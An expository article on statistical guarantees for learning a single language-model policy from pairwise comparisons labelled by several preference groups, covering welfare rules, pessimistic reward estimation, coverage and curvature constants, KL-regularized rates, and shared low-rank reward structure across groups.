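# Statistical guarantees for learning welfare-maximizing policies from multi-group comparison data

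## The learning problem and what a guarantee says

Developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to bring a model's answers closer to what people want. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward, a numerical score for each response, that makes the recorded choices likely, and train the model further towards responses that score well. They usually fit one reward for everybody. This does little harm when people broadly agree, but more when groups want different things from the same model, as patients and clinicians might from a medical assistant.

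Researchers who study multi-group comparison data record which group each comparison came from and look for a single model that serves all the groups well. They use rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a joint decision, to define what serving all the groups well means. They then use statistical learning theory to estimate how many comparisons it takes to satisfy such a rule approximately.

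The theory for a single preference came first. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed how the quality of what a model learns depends on the number of comparisons when a single reward underlies all of them. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a wider class of rewards. Both worked with offline data, which means the comparisons were collected beforehand and the learner cannot add more.

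Three multi-group papers followed between February and April 2024. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single reward cannot represent groups whose preferences differ, and proposed training for the worst-off group instead. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proved bounds for several welfare rules. It is the central work on the question, but it had been substantially rewritten by 2026, so it matters which version a theorem comes from. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added separate models for each user and also considered people who misreport their preferences.

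### Prompts, labelled comparisons and one policy

A group is a known source of preferences, which may be one person or many. There are M groups, and each supplies n comparisons. In each comparison, the group sees a prompt drawn at random from a fixed distribution and two responses drawn for that prompt, and chooses the response it prefers. The record contains the prompt, both responses, the choice and the group's label. With five groups and 2,000 comparisons each, the learner has 10,000 records, but only 2,000 are direct evidence of any one group's preferences.

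The problem here assumes that the learner knows which group made each choice, which makes it easier in one respect than the problem Chakraborty and colleagues study. They treat group membership as hidden and infer it from the choices, with an algorithm that alternates between guessing each person's group and refitting the rewards.

The learner produces a policy, a rule that assigns a response to every prompt. A deterministic policy always gives the same response to the same prompt, and a randomized one draws the response from a probability distribution. The problem needs a welfare rule because all groups receive the same policy. If each group could have its own, as in the personalization half of the work by Park and colleagues, there would be M learning problems with shared data, and no group would have to compromise.

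### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model connects choices to rewards. Write R_m(s, a) for the reward that group m attaches to response a on prompt s. The chance that group m prefers a to another response b is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(R_m(s, a) − R_m(s, b)))).

When two responses have equal rewards, the group has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance that it chooses the response with the higher reward is 62% for a gap of 1/2, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3. This noise lets the learner infer the size of the gap from how often the group chooses the response with the lower reward. If a group always chose the response with the higher reward, its comparisons would reveal its ranking but not how much better it finds one response than another.

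The formula depends only on gaps between rewards, so adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't affect the data. The scale of the rewards reflects how consistently the group chooses. A group that chooses consistently gets large gaps and a group that wavers gets small ones, whether it wavers from near-indifference or from inattention. Zhu and colleagues note that one could divide all rewards by an extra "temperature" parameter, which they set to 1. With one group, this choice doesn't change which policy is best. But when a rule adds up or compares the rewards of different groups, setting the temperature to 1 amounts to assuming that equally consistent choices express equally strong preferences.

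The learner also has to judge responses that nobody compared. For this the theory assumes a linear reward:

R_m(s, a) = ⟨θ_m, φ(s, a)⟩ + C0.

Here φ(s, a) is a known list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, θ_m is an unknown list of d weights for group m, and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". C0 is a fixed constant that matters when a welfare rule requires positive values. The features φ typically come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. Real reward training often adjusts the features too, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT model, but Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed to keep the analysis simple, which leaves only the d weights per group to learn.

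### Four welfare rules

The group value V_m(π) is the expected reward that policy π gives group m, averaged over prompts. A welfare rule turns the M group values into a judgement about the policy:

- Utilitarian welfare is their average, (V_1 + … + V_M)/M.
- Nash welfare is their geometric mean, (V_1 × … × V_M)^(1/M), and all values must be positive.
- Max-min welfare, also called egalitarian, is the smallest of them.
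- Leximin compares two policies by their worst-off groups, then in case of a tie by their second worst-off, and so on.

Suppose one policy gives three groups the values 1, 4 and 4, and another gives them 1, 2 and 9. Max-min welfare is 1 for both. Leximin ranks the first policy higher because its second-lowest value is 4 rather than 2. Utilitarian welfare is higher for the second policy, at 4 versus 3, and so is Nash welfare, though only slightly, at about 2.62 versus 2.52.

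Zhong and colleagues cite a result from welfare economics that only a one-parameter family of welfare functions satisfies a set of six axioms. One axiom is symmetry, which means that it does not matter which group is which. Another is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from the better-off to the worse-off. The utilitarian rule has parameter value 1, Nash has 0, and leximin is the limit as the parameter goes to minus infinity. Lower values give more weight to worse-off groups. Neither the axioms nor the comparison data determine which value to use, so somebody has to choose it.

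Definitions vary, and the differences change what a theorem covers. In their March 2024 version, Zhong and colleagues subtract each group's worst possible reward at each prompt, multiply the results across groups, and then average over prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and a policy gives one group rewards of 1 and 0 and the other group 0 and 1. Both group values are 1/2, so Nash welfare as defined above is 1/2. If the worst possible reward is 0, the subtraction changes nothing and the product is 0 on both prompts, so the average is also 0. Adopting this objective means seeking a compromise on every prompt, a stricter aim than a fair balance overall.

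Suboptimality is the welfare of the best policy minus the welfare of the learned one, both computed with the groups' true rewards. Because it measures the shortfall from the best available compromise, a policy with zero suboptimality may still be far from what a group would have chosen alone. Chakraborty and colleagues call that distance the "alignment gap" and measure it. Leximin ranks policies without giving each a single number, so the subtraction does not directly apply to it. The March 2024 theorem that Zhong and colleagues list under leximin concerns the smallest reward, which is the max-min criterion.

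### Two groups and three options

An example from Zhong and colleagues shows what the labels are for. It has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. Half the population values them at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half at 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Option | First half | Second half | Utilitarian | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
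| C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the learner pools the data by discarding the group labels and fitting one reward to everything. People in the first half choose A over B 62% of the time and people in the second half 38% of the time, so the pooled rate is 50%. For A against C the two rates are 73% and 27%, which also average to 50%, and the pooled rate for B against C is 50% too. A pooled reward therefore gives all three options the same score, and millions more comparisons would not separate them.

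Utilitarian welfare is also tied, so a utilitarian loses nothing by pooling here. Nash and max-min welfare both choose B. (Nash welfare requires positive values, but it still chooses B after adding any positive constant to every reward.) A learner who pools and breaks the tie at random picks an option worth nothing to half the population with probability 2/3. With labels, the learner can estimate the 62% and the 38% separately, recover each half's reward gaps, and find B.

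B's advantage depends on restricting the choice to deterministic policies, as Zhong and colleagues do when preferences follow rewards. A coin toss between A and C gives each half an expected reward of 1/2, the same as B. Someone might still prefer B because it gives everyone some reward for certain, but group values are expectations, so they are the same either way.

In the more general March 2024 version of the example, the compromise option is worth 1 − ε to both halves, for any ε between 0 and 1, and the paper asserts that the options are indistinguishable in pooled comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is true only at ε = 1/2, which gives the numbers in the table. At ε = 0.1, the compromise would win about 59% of pooled comparisons against either extreme, and a pooled reward would correctly rank it first. When ε is not 1/2, the options tie only if people choose without noise.

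Pooling can nevertheless fail outside this symmetrical case. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the pooled fit reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback, if some reward can produce that average. The Bradley–Terry model does not guarantee that such a reward exists. They also prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and those of a given group. This bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share shrinks, and it does not depend on the number of comparisons. In their experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text without favoring brevity.

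### How to read a bound

Most guarantees in this field have the same shape. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality of the learned policy is at most

constant × √(complexity / n).

For one group with a linear reward, the "complexity" term in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is d + log(1/δ). The guarantee applies to a method that chooses cautiously where data are scarce.

The data are random. Collecting them again would give different choices, usually different prompts and responses, and hence a different learned policy, but the groups' true rewards and the best policy would stay the same. So δ = 0.05 means that at most one such round in twenty would produce a policy worse than the bound allows. It does not mean that the policy suits 95% of people or works on 95% of prompts. Asking for more confidence loosens the bound only slightly, because δ enters through a logarithm. Lowering δ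 from 0.05 to 0.001 raises log(1/δ) from about 3 to about 7, which hardly matters when d is in the thousands.

The constant can matter much more. The bound of Zhu and colleagues contains the factor 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB), where L limits the length of the feature vector and B the length of the parameter vector, so that rewards lie between −LB and LB. This factor is about 5 when LB is 1, about 150 when LB is 5, and about 22,000 when LB is 10. Because it multiplies the error, the data requirement grows with its square, and raising LB from 1 to 5 increases the requirement nearly 900-fold. The factor grows this way because of the noise in the choices. Reward gaps of 9 and 10 both produce the same choice more than 999 times in 1,000, so they are very hard to tell apart from comparisons.

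Authors often leave such factors out of the displayed formula. Park and colleagues define the usual notation, in which O(g) means "at most some constant times g, once the argument is large enough", Ω(g) means "at least some constant times g", and a tilde over the O means that logarithms are hidden too. In the March 2024 version of Zhong and colleagues, even the algorithm contains a constant K with no stated value. Such a theorem shows a practitioner how the required number of comparisons changes with d, M or the target accuracy, but not how many comparisons to buy.

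That dependence follows from a line of algebra. To bring the bound down to a target Δ, the learner needs

n = constant² × complexity / Δ²

comparisons per group. This is the sample complexity. Halving Δ takes four times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times. The square comes from ordinary sampling error. If a group is evenly split on a pair, 100 comparisons estimate its preference with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and it takes 400 to get down to 2.5.

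### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An upper bound guarantees that a particular method's error will not exceed a stated amount if the assumptions hold. The true error may be far smaller, because the bound has to cover the worst problem that the assumptions allow. A weak upper bound may reflect a poor method or merely a clumsy proof.

A lower bound applies to every possible method. Zhu and colleagues prove one for a single reward. When d is above 6 and there is enough data, there is a set of features for which every method has suboptimality of at least a constant times √(d/n) on some problem. That problem can differ from method to method, so the result does not mean that every problem is hard. The rate matches their upper bound up to constants, so their cautious method achieves the best possible worst-case rate, and about d/Δ² comparisons are both sufficient and necessary, again up to constants.

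With several groups, the upper and lower bounds do not always match. In the March 2024 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues have bounds that differ by a factor of √r, where r is the number of dimensions that the groups' rewards share, and they attribute the gap to an open problem in classical estimation. Lower bounds also hold only under their assumptions. The √(d/n) limit, for example, applies to a learner who knows almost nothing about the d weights in advance. If the rewards of different groups resemble one another in some known way, that limit no longer applies, and each group may need far fewer comparisons of its own.

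## Learning one group's reward and choosing cautiously

The simplest way to learn what several groups want is to study each group separately, so the theory starts with a single group. In Zhu and colleagues' approach, the learner first estimates the group's reward from its n comparisons, then chooses a policy while allowing for errors in the estimate. Allowing for errors matters because an estimated reward can fit the comparisons well and still give a bad response the highest score.

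### Fitting the reward

Write x_i for the features of the first response in comparison i minus those of the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, the group chooses the first response with probability σ(⟨θ, x_i⟩), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the weights θ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equivalently, the learner minimizes the average over all comparisons of the loss

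−log σ(y_i ⟨θ, x_i⟩),

where y_i is 1 if the group chose the first response and −1 if it chose the second. This loss is convex, so ordinary numerical methods won't get stuck at a false minimum. Call the resulting estimate θ̂ and the true weights θ*.

How far θ̂ lies from θ* depends on which pairs the group saw. If the compared responses never differed in some feature, the data contain nothing about that feature's weight. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure the error with the data covariance Σ, the d × d matrix obtained by averaging x_i x_iᵀ over the comparisons. For an error u = θ̂ − θ*, the norm is

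‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀΣu) = √(average of ⟨u, x_i⟩²).

The right-hand side is the typical error (the root mean square) in the predicted reward gaps, taken over the pairs that the group compared. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (c/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Here c is an unspecified constant, and γ describes how sharply the loss curves.

The proof compares the slope of the average loss at the true weights θ* with the loss's curvature. The slope would be zero if the choices contained no noise. With noise, it is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), because n independent errors partly cancel in each of d directions. Let u = θ̂ − θ*. Moving from θ* to θ̂ raises the loss by at least γ‖u‖_Σ² through curvature, and the slope can lower it by at most the size of the slope times ‖u‖_Σ. Since the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*, the decrease must be at least as large as the increase, so γ‖u‖_Σ² is at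 most the slope times ‖u‖_Σ. Dividing by γ‖u‖_Σ gives the bound. If some direction has no data, a small multiple of the identity matrix is added to Σ, which need not worsen the rate.

The bound gives a confidence set consisting of all weights within distance f of θ̂, where f is the right-hand side above. This set is an ellipsoid, long in the directions about which the data give little information. Suppose a group compares option A with a standard reply 990 times and option B with the same reply 10 times. Let A have features (1, 0), B (0, 1) and the standard reply (0, 0), so that the two weights are the rewards of A and B relative to the standard reply. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0.01, and the ellipsoid extends about f on either side of the estimate for A and 10f for B.

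### When the highest estimate is the wrong choice

A learner who maximizes the estimated reward ignores the shape of that ellipsoid. Among many responses, some that the group rarely saw will have high estimates by luck, and the learner is liable to pick those. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with one prompt, four responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9) where this keeps happening however large n becomes.

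| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons set a1 against a2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison sets a2 against a3 and is the only evidence about the first weight. The group prefers a3 by one unit of reward, but under the Bradley–Terry model it still chooses a2 with probability 27%. If the group chooses a2, maximum likelihood will almost always make the first weight positive, and then a1 or a2 has the highest estimated reward. The true reward of either one is at least 1 lower than that of a4, the best response.

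Further comparisons of a1 with a2 do not correct this, so the policy does not improve. The proof counts only half of the unlucky cases, to allow for a poor estimate of the second weight, and the expected suboptimality still exceeds 0.1. Meanwhile ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ goes to zero, as the lemma guarantees, because the error in the first weight affects only one of the n comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times for each sample size. Again, the estimate converged while the policy remained poor. They built the example to fail, so the simulation confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. They link it to over-optimization, a pattern seen in practice, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as developers train a policy against a learned reward.

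### Pessimism and its proof

The remedy is pessimism: score each policy by its lowest value over the confidence set, then choose the policy with the best score. For a linear reward the minimum has a closed form. Let φ(π) be the average features of the responses that policy π gives. The score is

Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − f × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ(π) − v)‖.

The first part is the estimated value, and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. The vector v is a reference point that the learner may choose, and we set it to zero for now.

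In the four-response example, the penalty on a2 is f√n. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, this penalty does not shrink as n grows, and if the confidence radius is large enough, it rules out a2 whatever the result of the single comparison. The penalty on a4 is f√(n/(n − 1)), which goes to zero. (The paper omits the square root from this coverage term, but the conclusion is the same.) The response a3 has no penalty because its features are zero. A pessimistic learner therefore chooses a3, with a loss of 0.1, until the evidence for a4 outweighs a4's penalty.

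The general proof splits the suboptimality into three terms. Write J(π) for the true value, also measured relative to v, and π̂ for the policy that the learner chooses. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle term cannot be positive, because π̂ has the best score. The last term cannot be positive either if the true weights lie in the confidence set, because the lowest value over the set is then no higher than the true value. This leaves the first term, the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy. Any two points in the ellipsoid are at most 2f apart, so this term is at most 2f times the coverage of π*.

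Without pessimism, the last bracket would be the estimated value of π̂ minus its true value. Bounding that difference requires good data about whichever policy the learner chooses, and the learner tends to choose policies whose values are overestimated by chance. Pessimism removes this requirement and leaves only a condition on the best policy.

### The coverage coefficient

The condition on the best policy takes the form of a single number, the coverage coefficient:

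C* = ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ(π*) − v)‖.

With it, the guarantee for one group reads

suboptimality ≤ c × (C*/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

again with probability at least 1 − δ and with c absorbing the factor of 2.

In the earlier example, the group compared A with the standard reply 990 times and B with it 10 times. If A is the best option, C* is 1/√0.99, or about 1.005. If B is best, C* is 1/√0.01 = 10. The sample size needed for a given suboptimality grows with C*², so the guarantee requires about 100 times as many comparisons when B is best. This is reasonable because only one comparison in a hundred involves B. If the developers had split the comparisons evenly, C* would be about 1.41 in both cases.

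Now suppose the estimates are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and take f = 0.13, roughly two standard errors when choices are close to even. The pessimistic scores are then about 0.37 for A and −0.5 for B, so the learner picks A even though B has the higher estimate. If B is better by 0.3, this is a mistake, which the bound permits because C* is large. But the theorem also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner still does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well, including always giving A, whether or not the best policy is among them.

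The reference point v matters because comparisons measure only differences between options. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two options whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second weight but not the first, because both options have the same first feature. With v = 0, the coverage coefficient of the first option is about 10 when 0.01 is added to the diagonal of Σ, and about 100 when 0.0001 is added. But the first weight does not affect which option is better, and setting v = (1, 0) brings the coefficient below 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

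No method can avoid a larger worst-case error when coverage is poor. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this error of a constant times Λ√(d/n), where Λ is a cap on the coverage coefficient. The bound is therefore ten times as large for problems with coverage up to 10 as for problems with coverage near 1.

### The curvature constant

The remaining factor in the guarantee is 1/γ, where

γ = 1/(2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB)).

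As before, L bounds the length of the feature vector and B bounds the length of the weight vector. The curvature of the loss on one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first response. It equals 1/4 when both responses are equally likely to be chosen and falls towards zero as the choice becomes predictable. Rewards lie between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by at most 2LB, and γ is the curvature at that difference.

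Zhu and colleagues state the lemma with LB, but their proof uses 2LB. Zhan and colleagues quote a sample size that agrees with the proof. The factors of 5, 150 and 22,000 given earlier for LB = 1, 5 and 10 follow the printed statement. Under the proof, they become about 10, 22,000 and 485 million, and raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the data requirement by about five million instead of 900.

With LB = 2, γ is about 1/57, so the sample size includes a factor 1/γ² of about 3,200, compared with 16 if every choice were close to even. In the four-response example, L = √2 and B = 2, which makes γ even smaller, about 1/290. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the confidence radius is so wide that the pessimistic learner needs about 50 million comparisons before it switches from a3 to a4. Ordinary standard errors suggest that about 1,600 would be enough. The radius has to be valid for the most extreme rewards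 that L and B allow, even if the group never compares two responses whose rewards differ that much.

The lower bound shows that d and the coverage coefficient must appear in the bound. But it uses weight vectors of length at most 1, so it doesn't show how much of the exponential dependence on LB is unavoidable.

### Rewards that are not linear

When reward training adjusts the features as well as the weights, the reward is no longer linear in its parameters. Zhu and colleagues give an error bound for this case, but it includes a term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as a function of its parameters and does not vanish as n grows.

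Zhan and colleagues avoid this residual error by working with a class of candidate reward functions directly. They fit the most likely reward in the class and keep every other reward whose log-likelihood comes within a fixed margin of it. That collection replaces the ellipsoid. The learner then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over the collection, measured relative to a reference policy. With n comparisons, the suboptimality is at most a constant times

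C × κ × √(log(N/δ)/n).

N is a bracketing number, which counts roughly how many distinguishable sets of choice probabilities the class can produce. For linear rewards, log N is about d, up to logarithmic factors, which recovers the earlier rate. The factor κ plays the role of 1/γ and is one over the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. C compares the error on the target policy with the typical error on the compared pairs, for the worst reward in the class. C is zero when the target policy is the reference policy. So if the reference is the policy that generated the data, the learned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that policy.

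The result assumes that the true reward is in the class. A larger class makes this more plausible but also increases N. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their planning step is "computationally hard in general". They offer a version that replaces the hard constraint with a penalty and is feasible in practice.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that when people judge only whole responses, it is not enough for the data to cover each step of a response well. On some problems, a fixed loss remains no matter how many comparisons the learner has. Differences between the policy and the data can multiply across steps. If a policy's probabilities exceed those of the data by a factor of 2 at each of ten steps, they can exceed them by a factor of 1,024 over the whole sequence.

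### Faster rates with a KL penalty

When developers maximize a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a small η keeps the new policy close to the reference. Zhu and colleagues saw such penalties as a practical form of pessimism because they keep the policy near responses that the data cover.

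The penalty can also change the rate. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that, for a small enough target Δ, a number of comparisons of order 1/Δ suffices, where earlier analyses gave 1/Δ². The rate improves because the best penalized policy changes smoothly with the reward. A tiny error that could flip the choice between two options without a penalty only slightly changes their probabilities with one. Near an optimum, a small change in the probabilities lowers the penalized objective by an amount proportional to the square of the change. For two options with equal true rewards, an even reference policy and η = 1, an error of 0.1 in the estimated gap lowers the objective by about 0.00125, and an error of 0.05 lowers it by a quarter of that.

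That proof relies on a reference policy with good coverage and on a learner who can collect new comparisons. Guarantees from offline data also depend on coverage. An early offline result at the faster rate required data that cover all policies, an assumption that *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) calls strong. The usual, weaker condition requires the data to cover only the best policy. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), which uses Bradley–Terry comparisons, the coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy. If a response has probability 0.5 under the best policy and 0.005 under the reference policy, the coefficient is at least 100.

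Explicit pessimism still seems useful even with the penalty. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), offline methods without pessimism that reach the faster rate either assume coverage of all policies or need a sample size that grows exponentially with η. With pessimism, coverage of the best policy is enough, and the sample size grows only polynomially with η.

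*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) shows the same contrast for Q-learning, a method for decisions that unfold over H steps. Without pessimism, the sample size contains the factor exp(ηH(H + 1)), which is already about 160,000 for η = 1 and H = 3. Adding pessimism removes this factor. Both sample sizes are upper bounds, so the number of samples the methods actually need may differ less.

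The faster rate is for the shortfall in reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so it does not contradict the √(d/n) lower bound, which is for reward alone. A learner who cares only about reward has to make the penalty negligible by letting η grow in proportion to 1/Δ. The pessimistic Q-learning bound is proportional to η/Δ, so it then returns to order 1/Δ². The faster rate does help a developer who wants to stay near the reference policy for its own sake.

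These KL results each concern a single reward function. They look straightforward to extend to utilitarian welfare, since the average of the group rewards is itself a reward. Max-min welfare is harder. Suppose one group values options *a* and *b* at 1 and 0, another values them at 0 and 1, and the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/2. The best policy does the same. If the learner overestimates the first group's reward for *a* by 0.1, it equalizes the estimated group values by choosing *a* with probability 1/2.1, or about 0.476, and the worst-off group loses about 0.024. Halving the error only halves the loss. The minimum has a kink where the two groups are equally well off, and the KL penalty does not smooth it away, so a learner that optimizes estimated max-min welfare can fall back to the slower 1/√n rate.

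### Several groups, learned separately

The single-group lemma gives a baseline for M groups straight away. The learner fits each group's weights to that group's own n comparisons and builds a separate confidence set for each, allowing a failure probability of δ/M every time. The chance that at least one of the M sets misses its true weights is then at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's error, in the norm set by its own data, is at most

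(c/γ) × √((d + log(M/δ))/n).

Requiring all the sets to hold at once enlarges them only slightly, because M, like δ, enters only through the logarithm. With δ = 0.05, going from one group to a hundred raises log(M/δ) from about 3.0 to 7.6. The dimension d matters more, because each group needs enough comparisons of its own to estimate all d weights. M groups therefore need about M times as many comparisons in total as one group does, even if their rewards are nearly identical. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, the 2026 rewrite of a 2024 paper by Zhong, Gao and colleagues, keeps a confidence set for each group but estimates the rewards jointly to reduce the number of comparisons needed.

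## Groups whose rewards share a low-dimensional structure

Fitting each group's reward separately wastes information if the groups care about the same few qualities. Patients and clinicians may want very different answers from a medical assistant, yet both may judge answers by brevity and technical detail and weight the two differently. The patients' comparisons then help show how brevity appears in the feature vector, and the learner can use that information to estimate the clinicians' reward. Zhong and colleagues' estimator uses all the groups' data to learn the shared qualities, and each group's own data to learn how much that group cares about each one.

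### One subspace and M sets of weights

The model writes each group's parameter vector as

θ_m = U*α_m.

Here all groups share U*, a d × r matrix with orthonormal columns and r much smaller than d, while each group m has its own vector α_m of r weights. Because ⟨U*α_m, φ⟩ = ⟨α_m, U*ᵀφ⟩, a group's reward depends on the d features only through the r numbers in U*ᵀφ, which are the same for every group. The learner knows φ and must be given r, but it doesn't know U* or any of the weights.

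Groups can share a subspace and still have opposite preferences. If r = 1 and the single direction is brevity, one group can have weight 1 and prefer short answers while another has weight −1 and prefers long ones. Pooling equal amounts of their data would again give a flat reward, but a joint fit that keeps the group labels estimates the direction from both groups' data and each group's sign from its own choices.

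Sharing the structure reduces the number of unknowns from dM, when each group is fitted separately, to about dr + Mr. For d = 4,096, r = 5 and M = 100 groups, the total falls from 409,600 to 20,980, or from 4,096 to about 210 per group. With 1,000 groups, the shared model has only about 25 unknowns per group, because ten times as many groups share the unknowns in U*.

The exact count is slightly lower, since rotating the columns of U* and rotating the weights to match leaves every reward unchanged. With this adjustment, the shared model has (d − r)(M − r) fewer unknowns than separate fitting. The difference is zero when M = r, because any r vectors lie in some r-dimensional subspace. With five groups, for example, assuming r = 5 places no restriction on their rewards. The shared structure is informative only when there are more groups than shared dimensions (M > r).

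The learner fits the matrix and the M sets of weights jointly by maximum likelihood on all Mn comparisons, then sets θ̂_m = Ûα̂_m. Unlike the single-group loss, this joint loss is not convex, because the unknown matrix multiplies the unknown weights. The theorem applies to the exact minimizer but does not provide a way to find it.

### What the comparisons and the groups must look like

The shared model alone does not guarantee that every group benefits, so Zhong and colleagues also make one assumption about the features and another about the diversity of the groups. Both assumptions were already in the March 2024 version.

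The feature assumption concerns Σ*, the covariance of the feature differences that the learner would see with unlimited data. All its eigenvalues must satisfy

0 < C_min ≤ λ_d ≤ … ≤ λ_1 ≤ C_max.

The assumption requires the compared responses to differ in every one of the d directions. If two entries of φ are always equal, one eigenvalue is zero and the assumption fails. The single-group theory, by contrast, allowed directions with no data. The assumption also uses one Σ* for all groups, so patients and clinicians must compare responses drawn from the same distribution.

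For the diversity assumption, put the M parameter vectors side by side as the columns of a d × M matrix Θ*. The matrix Θ*Θ*ᵀ/M then has at most r non-zero eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the groups, taken together, care about each direction of the shared subspace. Let ν be the r-th largest and κ the ratio of the largest to ν. The assumption is

ν > 0 and κ ≤ a constant.

Each weight vector α_m must also have a length of order 1, which excludes groups that choose almost at random. The r eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the weight vectors, so if none is much larger than the others, each is about 1/r.

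Suppose r = 2, and 99 of 100 groups care only about the first quality while the last group cares only about the second. With weights of length 1, the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01, so κ is 99. The other 99 groups are indifferent to the second quality, so their comparisons carry no information about how it appears in the features. The last group has to find the second quality's direction among d dimensions from its own n comparisons, as it would if it were learning alone. Diversity in this sense requires several groups to care about each quality, so a single unusual group doesn't provide it. That group may well be the worst-off group, whose value determines max-min welfare.

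These assumptions come from the theory of few-shot learning, in which a learner uses many source tasks to reduce the data needed for a new target task. Earlier work assumed that tasks are drawn at random from a population. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) show in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* that under this assumption, the error on a new task may fall no faster than 1/√T in the worst case, where T is the number of source tasks, however many samples each one supplies. This is because a random draw of tasks can miss a direction, and more samples from the same tasks won't reveal it.

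Du and colleagues therefore replaced random sampling with conditions on the tasks that the learner actually has, including a diversity condition equivalent to a bound on κ. For linear regression with T source tasks of n₁ samples each, a target task with n₂ samples and a shared subspace of dimension k, their rate for the excess squared error is, up to logarithms,

dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂.

The first term is the error from learning the subspace, which uses all n₁T source samples. The second is the error from learning k weights for the target task, and it replaces the d/n₂ error the learner would have without the source tasks. The feature condition is looser than the one for comparisons because the source tasks may have different covariances, as long as each is at least c times the target's in every direction. The bound worsens in proportion to 1/c.

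Tripuraneni and colleagues obtained a similar result at the same time. Du and colleagues describe it as a special case of their own because it requires every task to have identity covariance. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, then extended the theory beyond linear models. In their result, the data needed to learn the shared representation from t tasks grow as C(H) + tC(F), where C(H) is the complexity of the possible representations and C(F) is the complexity of the part specific to each task. In the linear case these are about dr and r, which gives dr + tr, the same as the count of unknowns above.

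### The bound for every group

Zhong and colleagues carried this theory over from regression to comparisons. Theorem 3.3 in their 2026 revision states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's error satisfies

‖θ̂_m − θ*_m‖_Σm ≤ c × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ))/n).

Here Σ_m is the covariance of the group's own comparisons. The theorem requires n to be well above d + log(M/δ).

The bound for fitting each group separately has d + log(M/δ) in the numerator over n. The new bound replaces d with r² plus a term that shrinks as the number of groups grows. With very many groups, only r² and the confidence term remain in the numerator, and the number of features matters only through the condition on n.

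The confidence term in the March 2024 version contained r log(M/δ)/M in place of log(M/δ), so the allowance for covering all the groups at once vanished as M grew. A bound with this property can't hold in general. If r = 1 and the learner already knows U* exactly, each group has one unknown weight, which the learner must estimate from that group's n comparisons. Among a million such groups, the worst estimate will typically be off by about five standard errors, and data from the other groups can't correct it. The squared error of the worst group must therefore grow with log M, as it does in the revision. An appendix to the revision restates the theorem with the older expression, but the proof there ends with the newer one.

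The correction usually makes little numerical difference, since log(M/δ) is about 10 for δ = 0.05 and M = 1,000 groups. The correction matters when r is very small and M is very large.

### The proof

The proof first bounds the total error over all groups, then uses that bound to show that the learner has nearly found the right subspace, and finally bounds the error in each group's own weights.

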